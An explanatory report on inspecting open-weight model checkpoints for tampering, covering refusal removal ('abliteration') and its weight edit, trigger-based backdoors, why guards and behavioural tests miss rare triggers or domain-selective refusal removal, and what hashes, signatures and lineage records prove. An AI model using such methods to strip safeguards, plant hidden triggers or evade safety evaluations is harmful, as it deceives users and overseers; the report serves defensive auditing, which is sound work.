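# Checking a released AI model for tampering by inspecting its files, weights and activations

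## What is a model checkpoint, and what counts as tampering with it?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, typically billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of open-weight models. Most people get them from the Hugging Face Hub, a website that hosts models much as GitHub hosts code. Anyone with an account can upload a model there, including an altered copy of someone else's. People who download a model may want to know what they have received before they use it. Artifact inspection is an attempt to find out by examining the model's files, its weights, its ancestry and the numbers it computes internally,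 but not the text it writes.

### The files in a download

A checkpoint is the saved state of a trained model, in practice a folder. Nearly all of its size comes from the weights, which are stored as tensors (named blocks of numbers, mostly rectangular tables). The usual file format is safetensors. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes a simple header followed by raw numerical data, with no executable code. Hugging Face designed the format to replace pickle, an older Python format that can run arbitrary code on the machine that loads it. People who run models on home computers often use GGUF instead, which packs the model for that hardware.

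The remaining files are small, and the model will not work properly without them. A configuration file gives the number of layers and their sizes. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the numbered pieces that a model takes as input. The chat template is a short script that arranges instructions and messages into the single text the model receives. FriendliAI (2025), a model hosting company, reports that chat may break without a template and that output can run on forever without a defined end-of-text token. Some repositories also contain Python code for an unusual architecture. The uploader normally describes the model and its origin in a README, called the model card.

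### Ordinary descendants

Most people who publish a model do so for others to change it. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lists four possible relations between a model and its base, the earlier model it derives from.

A fine-tune is the base model after further training on new examples, which may change every weight slightly. An adapter leaves the base unchanged and stores a small weight change in a separate file. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Model Publishing & Model Cards*, a 2026 course page, advises beginners to publish the adapter by default and document the exact revision of the base it belongs to. A developer can also combine the adapter with the base and upload one full-sized model, but the file then doesn't distinguish the base weights from the change. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. A quantized copy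 stores the same model at lower numerical precision to use less memory. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes compression from 32 bits per number to 8, 4 and even 1.58.

These steps can be applied one after another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the declared family relationships among 1.86 million models on the Hub. One family tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. IBM's model had eighteen direct children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen had children of their own. Any of the 146 descendants can legitimately differ from IBM's file in every byte.

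The family tree depends on what uploaders choose to declare. An uploader names the base model in a field of the model card, and the Hub infers the type of relation unless the uploader sets it. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no card. A declared base is therefore a useful lead, but an inspector who relies on it is trusting the uploader.

### When a change is tampering

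From here on, tampering means a change to a checkpoint that is undisclosed, harmful or both. Uploading a 4-bit copy under the name of the full-precision original is mild tampering, because the change is undisclosed. Stripping a model's safeguards and saying so in its name is disclosed, so it counts as tampering only if it is harmful, which is disputed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that the procedure merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Security specialists in the same article were more concerned.

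The most visible kind of tampering is refusal removal. Developers usually train a model to decline certain requests, such as a request for working malware, and refusal removal undoes that training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes several methods. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal state that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and drives refusal. Other methods retrain the model on examples with the refusals filtered out, or merge it with a model that has already lost its refusals. Sokhansanj cites one team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under 200 dollars, and another that did so for Llama 2 with 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Weidmann's tool, Heretic, came out in late 2025 and reduced the process to a single command.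 10a Labs counted about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterwards. The 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones.

A backdoor is harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the input. For example, a coding model might write sound programs but insert a security hole when a prompt contains a particular odd phrase. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), which announces a scanner for open-weight models, lists threats that include backdoors added by fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights, and the substitution of one checkpoint for another.

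An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the files around them. A rewritten chat template can insert extra instructions into every conversation, and code in the repository can perform arbitrary actions when it runs. Inspecting only the weights would not reveal these changes.

### How many there are, and which ones matter

Many models without refusals are labelled as such, because people search for them. According to Stokel-Walker, more than 6,500 models on the Hub had the tags "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. In October Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that was named for use in offensive cyber operations, but left up other models from the same account that were marketed as abliterated or unrestricted.

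10a Labs counted more kinds of repository and reached a larger total of 12,360, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 are original uncensored models. Another 8,164 are compressed copies of such models, 547 are merges and 178 are datasets. The company found candidates by searching for keywords and by going through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. A language model, GPT-5, then sorted them in a single pass, and nobody measured the accuracy of the sorting. Sokhansanj's earlier count of 8,608 repositories also began from keywords, including "roleplay", so it will have included some models built for fiction that may refuse as much as before. The three totals overlap, so adding them would count some repositories more than once.

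The Hub had 2.43 million public model repositories at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million by the end of July, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026), which summarises Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. The models in 10a Labs' count would be about half of one per cent of that. Most repositories get little use: 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Legitimate derivatives far outnumber the models 10a Labs counted. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to the same report, which Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) a figure of more than 300,000 for Qwen's "ecosystem", perhaps because its count isn't limited to the Hub.

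A model with "abliterated" in its name doesn't need a detector. The hard case is a checkpoint with an ordinary name, such as a medical fine-tune of Qwen, that has lost its refusals or gained a backdoor. The counts are almost no help in estimating how common this is, because they all start largely from words that uploaders chose to use. It can also happen without malice. Someone can build a merge on an uncensored parent and rename it without mentioning the parent, and the next person to compress it may not know where it came from. 10a Labs could not establish the original base for 6.3% of its entries, mostly repackaged copies of models with custom names and no record of their base.

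### Identity, change and safety

Someone inspecting such a checkpoint may have any of three questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The question of identity is whether this is the file that the publisher released. This can be checked with hashes and signatures, without understanding the model. The question of change is how the checkpoint under inspection, the candidate, differs from its declared base. Answering it requires a reference, which is a trusted model to compare the candidate with. The question of safety is how the model will behave in use, which is what people usually care about.

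An exact copy of an abliterated model passes the identity check, because it is the file its publisher released. A 4-bit copy of Gemma made in good faith fails the same check against Google's file, even though it will behave much like the original. Knowing what changed doesn't show whether a model is safe either. A candidate that matches its base perfectly has all the base's faults. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, also points out that one common measure of weight changes responds to any edit of a certain shape, so a model whose owner has strengthened its refusals can look like one that has lost them.

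Artifact inspection mainly helps establish which model a checkpoint contains and whether it has been changed, and gives partial evidence about safety. It can involve running the model. Google's scanner, for example, passes pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through a model and reads the activations, the internal numbers they produce, without generating a reply. An output guard, by contrast, is a filter that scores a model's inputs or outputs while it is in use. Researchers still use generated text to check whether their detectors were right. Hurtado had a guard model classify the replies of each model suspected of abliteration, and treated those classifications as the correct answers.

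### Weights, activations and the difference between two models

The inspection methods use a little linear algebra, which a toy model can illustrate. As a real model processes a token, it carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. The list is 4,096 numbers long in many models, but only two in the toy model. A model's activations are all the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed.

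Suppose the stream holds (1, 1) when it reaches a layer whose weight matrix has the rows (3, 4) and (1, 2). Multiplying gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The layer adds (7, 3), and the stream becomes (8, 4). (Real layers contain further steps, which the example leaves out.)

Suppose we run a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones through the toy model, and average the stream over each batch. If the averages are (9, 4) and (2, 4), they differ by (7, 0), so the refusal direction is the first coordinate. Abliteration changes the matrix so that its output has no component in that direction. In this example, it replaces the top row with zeros. The same input now yields (0, 3), and the stream ends at (1, 4). In general, if W is the matrix and r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, abliteration replaces W with W − r rᵀW. An abliterator does this to many matrices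 throughout the model.

An inspector who has both versions can subtract the reference's matrix from the candidate's to get the weight difference, which here has the rows (−3, −4) and (0, 0). Any matrix splits into independent pieces, each of which responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. The strength of a piece is its singular value, and the number of pieces with a strength above zero is the rank. The difference here has a single piece, of strength √(3² + 4²) = 5, so its rank is one. Hurtado uses the strongest piece's share of the total squared strength, which here is 25/25, or 1.

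A fine-tune might instead change the same matrix by the rows (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.3). The singular values are then 0.4 and 0.3, the rank is two, and the strongest piece has 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, of the total. In a matrix with thousands of directions, a diffuse change can score much lower. Quantization is diffuse because it rounds every number separately, and the rounding errors have little direction in common.

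A low-rank change doesn't necessarily mean tampering, because LoRA adapters have low rank by design to keep them small. A full change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 16,777,216 numbers. An adapter of rank 8 instead stores two thin matrices whose product is the change, and together they take only 65,536 numbers. Many harmless models will therefore show the same concentrated kind of difference as an abliterated one.

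### How to read an accuracy figure

Most tests of a checkpoint produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a checkpoint is flagged. For example, if three tampered checkpoints score 9, 7 and 4 and two clean ones score 5 and 1, a threshold of 6 flags two of the three tampered checkpoints and neither of the clean ones. The test's true positive rate, the share of tampered checkpoints that it flags, is then 67%, and its false positive rate, the share of clean checkpoints that it flags, is zero. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all three tampered checkpoints but also flags one of the two clean ones.

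AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a test's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random tampered checkpoint scores above a random clean one. The example has six such pairs, and the tampered model scores higher in all but one, where it scores 4 and the clean model scores 5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

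A test that performs well on a balanced set of examples can still produce mostly false alarms on a hub where tampering is rare. If 50 of 10,000 checkpoints have been tampered with, a test with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 45 tampered models and 995 clean ones, so about 96% of its warnings would be false.

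## Why do a model's outputs not settle whether it was altered?

Output guards and behavioural tests are both worth having, but neither can establish that a downloaded checkpoint is intact. Both examine what the model writes when it is run. An output guard filters text while the model is in use, and a behavioural test samples the model's answers before anyone relies on them. People often confuse the two because both label text.

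### How an output guard works

Many output guards are language models, often smaller than the model they protect. The operator gives the guard the user's prompt, the model's reply or both, and the guard returns a label that determines whether the text goes through. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example. The guard receives a safety policy, a list of categories and the conversation so far. It returns a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category such as violence or self-harm and, for replies, a line indicating whether the model refused. A second version scores each token as the main model produces it, so the operator can stop a reply partway through.

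These labels depend on a policy that somebody chose. Qwen3Guard has a strict setting, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose one, which counts them as safe. The Qwen Team compared the settings by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe texts a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are right. On OpenAI's moderation test, the largest version scored 68.8 when strict and 81.3 when loose. On another test, Aegis, the same version scored 91.4 when strict and 76.0 when loose. The two tests define unsafe text differently.

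Large providers build more elaborate systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more compute. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the protected model's activations as input. *PGuard* (2026) calls such guards native, and calls a guard external if it is a separate model that works from the query and response. The four public guards in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) are external and classify only raw text. A native guard uses the model's internals, but it still classifies only individual exchanges.

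### What a guard's verdict is about

Hurtado objects to using guards as tamper detectors because "they score generations, not the model". An external guard computes its label from the text, so it can distinguish an intact copy of Gemma from an abliterated one only where their texts differ. If both copies answer a request for a bread recipe with the same recipe, the guard must give them the same label. Most conversations will be like this one, because people who abliterate a model usually want to keep its ordinary abilities.

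A modified model and an unmodified one are likely to respond differently to harmful requests, but a single harmful reply is weak evidence of tampering. By Sokhansanj's figures for compliance with unsafe requests, a modified model is about four times as likely as an unmodified one to give a harmful reply. If one checkpoint in 200 has had its refusals removed, a single harmful reply raises the probability that this is one of them from 0.5% to about 2%. If a guard blocks the request before it reaches the model, the operator doesn't learn how the model would have answered.

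A guard is also separate from the checkpoint. It is its own program or a classifier attached to the running model, so whoever runs the weights can leave it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes input and output filters as very valuable to release alongside an open model, but trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights. Nobody can monitor every copy of an open model from one place, either. Good safety results reported with a guard switched on apply to the whole system, and someone who downloads only the weights gets just part of that system.

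*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that people who host an open model can substantially raise its rate of harmful replies without changing its weights. A harmful reply from somebody else's server may therefore result from how the host runs the model. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared two guard systems that were protecting different Claude models. They judged that the difference in models hardly affected the comparison, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier. If they are right, a good safety record for a guarded service is poor evidence about the model behind the guard.

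### Behavioural tests and the inputs nobody tried

A behavioural test can leave out the guard and question the model directly. The tester assembles a set of prompts, runs each one through the model once or several times, and has a person or a classifier label the replies. The result is a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. (The classifier is often a guard model doing a second job.)

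Testing a model with unsafe requests works well for detecting ordinary abliteration. At the average rates Sokhansanj found, 20 unsafe requests would draw about 16 harmful replies from a modified model and about four from an unmodified one. Detection is harder when the change affects only a few inputs, and a backdoor is the extreme case.

Let ε be the share of prompts that contain the trigger, and suppose the tester draws m prompts at random. The probability that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − ε)^m, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts has a 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%, chance of including it.

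*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) rearranges the formula to find how many prompts a tester needs. If the trigger appears in a fraction ε of prompts, the tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε prompts to keep the chance of missing it down to η. For a 95% chance of finding the trigger, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε prompts.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance of meeting it in 1,000 prompts | Chance in 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
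|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | about 3 million |

Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). If a trigger appears in one in a million prompts, a service handling a billion prompts a day would receive it about 1,000 times daily.

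Even these figures overstate how well testing works, because an attacker chooses the trigger. Four words picked at random from a list of 10,000 can form 10^16 different phrases. No test set will contain the right one by luck, but the attacker can type it at any time. Srivastava's analysis therefore uses two frequencies for the trigger, one for testing and a higher one for deployment. The tester also has to recognise the bad reply, and a small security hole in an otherwise sound program is easy to overlook.

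Srivastava proves that following up on suspicious answers does not improve a tester's chances in the worst case. In the proof, a random function determines which inputs are triggers, so knowing whether some prompts are triggers gives no information about the next one. The altered model behaves exactly like a safe model on all other inputs, so its ordinary replies contain no clues. However the tester chooses m prompts, the chance of hitting a trigger is at most m × ε, which is again 1% in the example. This result concerns the hardest-to-detect backdoors one could construct, and does not establish whether real ones, which usually come from training on poisoned examples, are as well hidden.

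Jones and colleagues found a way to predict some rare failures from a small test. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad reply, even when that probability is far below 1%. They then fit a line through the ten highest values, on a transformed scale, and extend it to predict the highest value in a much larger set of prompts. From 900 prompts they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, and that the probability of a bad reply rises gradually from one prompt to another. A backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase may give near-zero values for every test prompt, in which case the line would not give a useful forecast.

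Selective refusal removal can also escape a test. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) describes models that had lost their refusals in one domain but kept a refusal rate of up to 99% on routine safety checks. An overall refusal rate is an average over topics, so a topic with few prompts hardly affects it. If 2% of a test's prompts concern one domain, a model that refuses everything else and nothing in that domain still scores 98%. Testers can reduce this problem by including enough prompts in each domain and reporting each separately, but this only covers the domains they think to test.

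### What auditors gain from looking inside

The general argument against relying on outputs comes from the debate over how to audit AI companies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs. One with white-box access can also inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation and other records of how the developer made the system.

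Several objections to black-box audits apply directly to a downloaded checkpoint. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss backdoors and other unusual failures. Auditors who see only the final output can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Most important here, a query can reveal a failure by producing it, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can guarantee that a black-box system has none.

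Casper and colleagues mainly argue that companies should open closed models to auditors. Someone who downloads an open-weight model already has white-box access and lacks only the outside-the-box records, which the uploader may not have kept. The paper mostly surveys other people's findings. Casper and colleagues say that thoroughly understanding a model's computations is a way to find evidence against failures, but they concede that nobody has yet scaled such analysis to large models.

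*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) later measured how much the extra access helps by simulating three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. In one, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and used a neural network to try to separate honest answers from swapped ones. With only the classifiers' yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer (the final stage of internal computation) added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05.

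Their other audits had different results. Access to a model's internals added little when the auditor estimated the gap between its average predictions for two groups of people, because that gap is a property of the outputs. The benefit was intermediate for detecting lies by large language models. With the reply text alone, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.91 depending on the model, and activations from a single layer raised it by 0.13 on average. Even with full access, performance fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from the detector's training data.

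None of these experiments involved a tampered checkpoint, and the researchers chose the swapped answers to look plausible, so a result near chance is unsurprising. The experiments do suggest that a model's outputs are enough to answer questions about the outputs themselves, such as how often the model favours one group, but are much weaker evidence of where an answer came from. Whether somebody altered the model is a question about where its answers came from. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only query it. Only the first team uncovered the model's hidden objective, but the game can't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data.

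Inspecting a model's internals can also show testers what to look for in its outputs. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports substantial bias in models that had appeared nearly unbiased in a black-box test. A differently designed black-box test then confirmed the bias, which the first test had failed to elicit.

### The case for judging by behaviour

In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an auditor of commercial algorithms defends black-box methods against Casper and colleagues' criticisms point by point. The auditor argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, while the engineers who will fix the problem should find its cause. The auditor also denies that black-box audits rely on guessing at inputs, because a good audit uses all the available records of how a system treated real people. *From Transparency to Accountability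 and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

This argument is persuasive for a system with years of recorded decisions. A checkpoint uploaded to the Hub last week has no such record, and even if it did, past traffic would not contain a trigger that an attacker is saving for later. Still, people care about weights only because of how they affect what the model does, so an unaltered model that gives dangerous advice is a worse choice than an altered one that doesn't.

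Queries can also be effective when the flaw is common. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and mixed them with eight clean ones. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also raised many false or trivial alarms. A script that the researchers wrote with the types of flaw in mind found all 24. However, these models had only 25 inputs, and the flaws confined to a subgroup affected 6% to 13% of patients. By the formula above, 50 patients chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one from a 6% subgroup, but random queries are far less likely to include a secret phrase, which is many orders of magnitude rarer.

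Comparing two models' outputs can be more sensitive than judging one model's replies. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) compared the next-token scores of a base model and its fine-tune, a test that took little compute. It exposed 46 of 47 backdoored models, while a summary of the weights exposed 40, though the difference could be chance. The tester did not know the trigger, so these backdoors must have affected the models' outputs even when it was absent. Srivastava's worst case assumes that they would not.

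A guard can stop a harmful reply whatever the model's origin, so an organisation that has to run a checkpoint of uncertain history should use one. Anthropic's system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, and people hired to defeat it spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight of the dangerous questions in the exercise. But a guard protects only against what its policy covers. Qwen3Guard's nine categories include violence, self-harm and copyright, but none is specifically about insecure code, so a coding model with a backdoor could write insecure code that the guard labels safe.

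### What good and bad answers prove

A single bad answer proves that the model can behave badly under the settings used, but not that anyone altered it, because intact models sometimes comply with harmful requests too. The tester can also run the declared base on the same prompts with the same settings. If the base refuses nearly all of them and the candidate answers nearly all of them, the two checkpoints are different. The cause may still be innocent, because well-meant fine-tuning can also bring out harmful behaviour, as Casper and colleagues point out in their paper on open-weight models.

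Good answers support a narrower conclusion. By the earlier formula, if 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the expected traffic produce no bad reply, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 such prompts would produce one. That limit allows up to about one bad reply a month for someone who sends the model 100 prompts a day, and up to about 300 a day for a service that receives a million prompts a day. It holds only for prompts like those in the test, and an attacker with a secret trigger will send a different kind.

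## What do hashes, signatures and lineage records prove?

Anyone with a trustworthy record of a model file's original bytes can detect an alteration without running the model, because any alteration changes the bytes. This works even if the attacker picked a trigger that no test contains. Hashes and signatures come from ordinary software, where Linux distributions have signed their packages for decades. People use them to check whether a file is the original, and lineage records can document how someone made one model from another.

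### From a hash to a public log

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, the file's hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit hash, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a download has the expected hash, it is the expected file.

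Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a matching hash is evidence of origin only if the user got the expected value from a trustworthy place. Someone who uploads a backdoored model can publish its correct hash beside it. Many programs record a file's hash when they first download it and compare later downloads with that hash. This shows that the bytes have stayed the same, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes", as Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing is for the bad days*.

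A checkpoint consists of several files, so the publisher lists them in a manifest with a hash for each. If every hash matches, the user has all the listed files, unaltered. The hashes don't protect files missing from the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, but not the templates. Signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack.

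Anyone can write a manifest, so the publisher signs it. The publisher uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to produce a signature that fits only this manifest. Others check the signature with a matching public key, which the publisher gives to everyone. The manifest contains the hashes, so one signature protects all the files. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, a signing tool for models, the program checks the signature and then recomputes every hash. Success proves that someone with the private key approved exactly these files, but not who that was.

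A certificate ties the key to a name. A company can issue its own certificates, or a publisher can use Sigstore, a public service that removes the need to guard a key for years. The publisher logs in to an existing account, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account, and the publisher signs with it. The user has to tell the checking program which account and login provider to expect. A successful check proves that someone with access to that account signed the manifest, but that person could be a thief. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that gave anyone who stole a single login token permanent signing access.

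Sigstore also enters each signing in a public log, where nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed. The checking program can confirm that a signature appears in the log, and a publisher that monitors the log can spot signatures that someone else has made in its name. But the log doesn't record where someone later got the file. A signed file uploaded to two registries has the same signature in both (*Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, 2026).

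### One release and two altered copies

Suppose a publisher signs a model whose 7 billion weights fill a 14 GB file. Someone else changes one weight in a copy. A volunteer makes an honest 4-bit copy for people whose computers have less memory.

The official file's hash matches the one in the manifest and the signature is valid, so anyone who downloads it has what the publisher released. The copy with one changed weight has a different hash and fails the check. The failure doesn't show how many weights changed or whether the change matters. The 4-bit copy also fails, although nobody tampered with it.

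A hash mismatch shows that a file has changed, but it doesn't show that the change is harmful. An audit of 2,500 trending and new models on the Hub, published by HackerNoon, found 16 downloads that did not match the hash in the repository. The auditor attributed the mismatches to corrupted files rather than malware.

The volunteer could sign the 4-bit copy too. A valid signature would show that the volunteer vouches for the copy, but not that it was made from the official weights, since a dishonest volunteer could also sign a backdoored copy. To link the copy to the official weights, somebody has to quantize those weights again in the same way and compare the hashes.

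*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigated whether outsiders could do this for 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the Hub. For up to 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available. The quantizing program uses calibration data to determine which weights matter most. But none of the 198 repositories recorded how the publisher had built the quantizing program, including the type of processor and the compiler's arithmetic settings.

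Compiler settings can change the bytes in a quantized file. When a processor multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it may round once or twice, depending on how the compiler translated the program. The tiny difference can lead the program to choose a different scale for a block of weights. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files, one 4-bit and one 8-bit file from each of four Qwen repositories. The model cards gave enough detail to reproduce only one. With the right compiler setting and the exact precision of each tensor, seven matched bit for bit on an x86 processor. But they could not regenerate the calibration data. When they recomputed it for one model from the same text, 141 of the 335 tensors differed, so a publisher has to supply the original data.

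An exact match proves that the 4-bit copy is a faithful quantization of particular weights. It doesn't show that those weights are safe, because a faithful quantization of a malicious model also matches. A near match is much weaker evidence. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among the differences between untampered builds, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit entirely.

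### Records of parents and training

Lineage records extend the same idea to every step in a model's history. Each record contains the parent model's hash, the step applied to it, the resulting model's hash and the signer. If a medical fine-tune's record lists the hash of a Qwen release as its parent, and a 4-bit copy's record lists the fine-tune's hash, a user can trace the copy back to Alibaba's file.

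Several groups have proposed what the records should contain. According to Liu and Tsai, a draft on quantization submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, calls for recording the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program, with an error tolerance for each layer. The draft is one contributor's proposal, not an adopted standard, and Liu and Tsai warn that a targeted edit can stay within such tolerances. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests entering the hashes of training datasets in a public log before training starts, so that nobody can revise the record later.

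A valid signature on such a record proves who made the claim, but not that the claim is true. Someone who fine-tuned an uncensored copy of Gemma could sign a record naming Google's official file as the parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on the Hub declared a base model, though some of the rest may not have one, and only 7.1% declared their training data. When a record is missing or doubtful, an inspector can try to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, but the result is a statistical judgement.

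A user could verify a training step by repeating it, as with quantization, but this takes a lot of computation and often fails to produce the same bytes, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Another approach is to train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This takes far less computation than a mathematical proof, but the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the protection of its keys.

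The other is a cryptographic proof that training followed the stated procedure. Such a proof can keep the data and weights secret. Casper and colleagues cite several systems that produce them. One, published by Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew only in proportion to model size, each step for a language model with 7 billion parameters, 700 times as many, would take about a week to prove. Fine-tuning often takes hundreds of steps or more. Proving something narrower, such as a fact about an adapter's structure, can be much easier.

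A hardware statement or a proof can show that a particular program turned particular data into a particular model, but it will be just as valid if somebody has poisoned the data.

### What hubs and companies do in 2026

The main signing scheme made for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Version 1.0 of its software came out in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that can cover weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets together. Publishers can sign with Sigstore, a company certificate or a plain key. C2PA, a coalition best known for signed records of how people made or edited an image, has guidance on attaching similar records to AI models.

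NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, have a badge, and users can check the signatures with NVIDIA's public certificate. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so a successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that they match Meta's.

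OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signs each upload under the uploader's account, checks the signature and displays the result. Access controls determine who may sign for an organisation such as Meta. A signature added at upload can't show whether somebody altered the model before the upload.

Signing is rare on the Hugging Face Hub. In 2023, about 1,240 of 2.02 million recorded changes to roughly 100,000 models there were signed, and the Hub marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. That year, 97.1% of the files added to Maven Central, a Java repository that requires signing, were signed. The Hub's figures count signatures on individual changes to a repository, not OMS signatures on whole releases. *modelvet*'s developer, whose tool looks for OMS signatures, calls them "essentially unadopted" on Hugging Face but gives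 no count.

Every fine-tune, merge or compression requires a new signature, and larger files take longer to hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some models exceed a terabyte and describes hashing them on ordinary processors at every stage as impractical. It proposes using graphics processors instead.

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software and licences. CycloneDX and SPDX are the usual formats. Software can fill in much of the list, but only from information that somebody has recorded. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that the tools rely on metadata that practitioners already find incomplete or badly organised, and that both model producers and users associate the tools with extra work.

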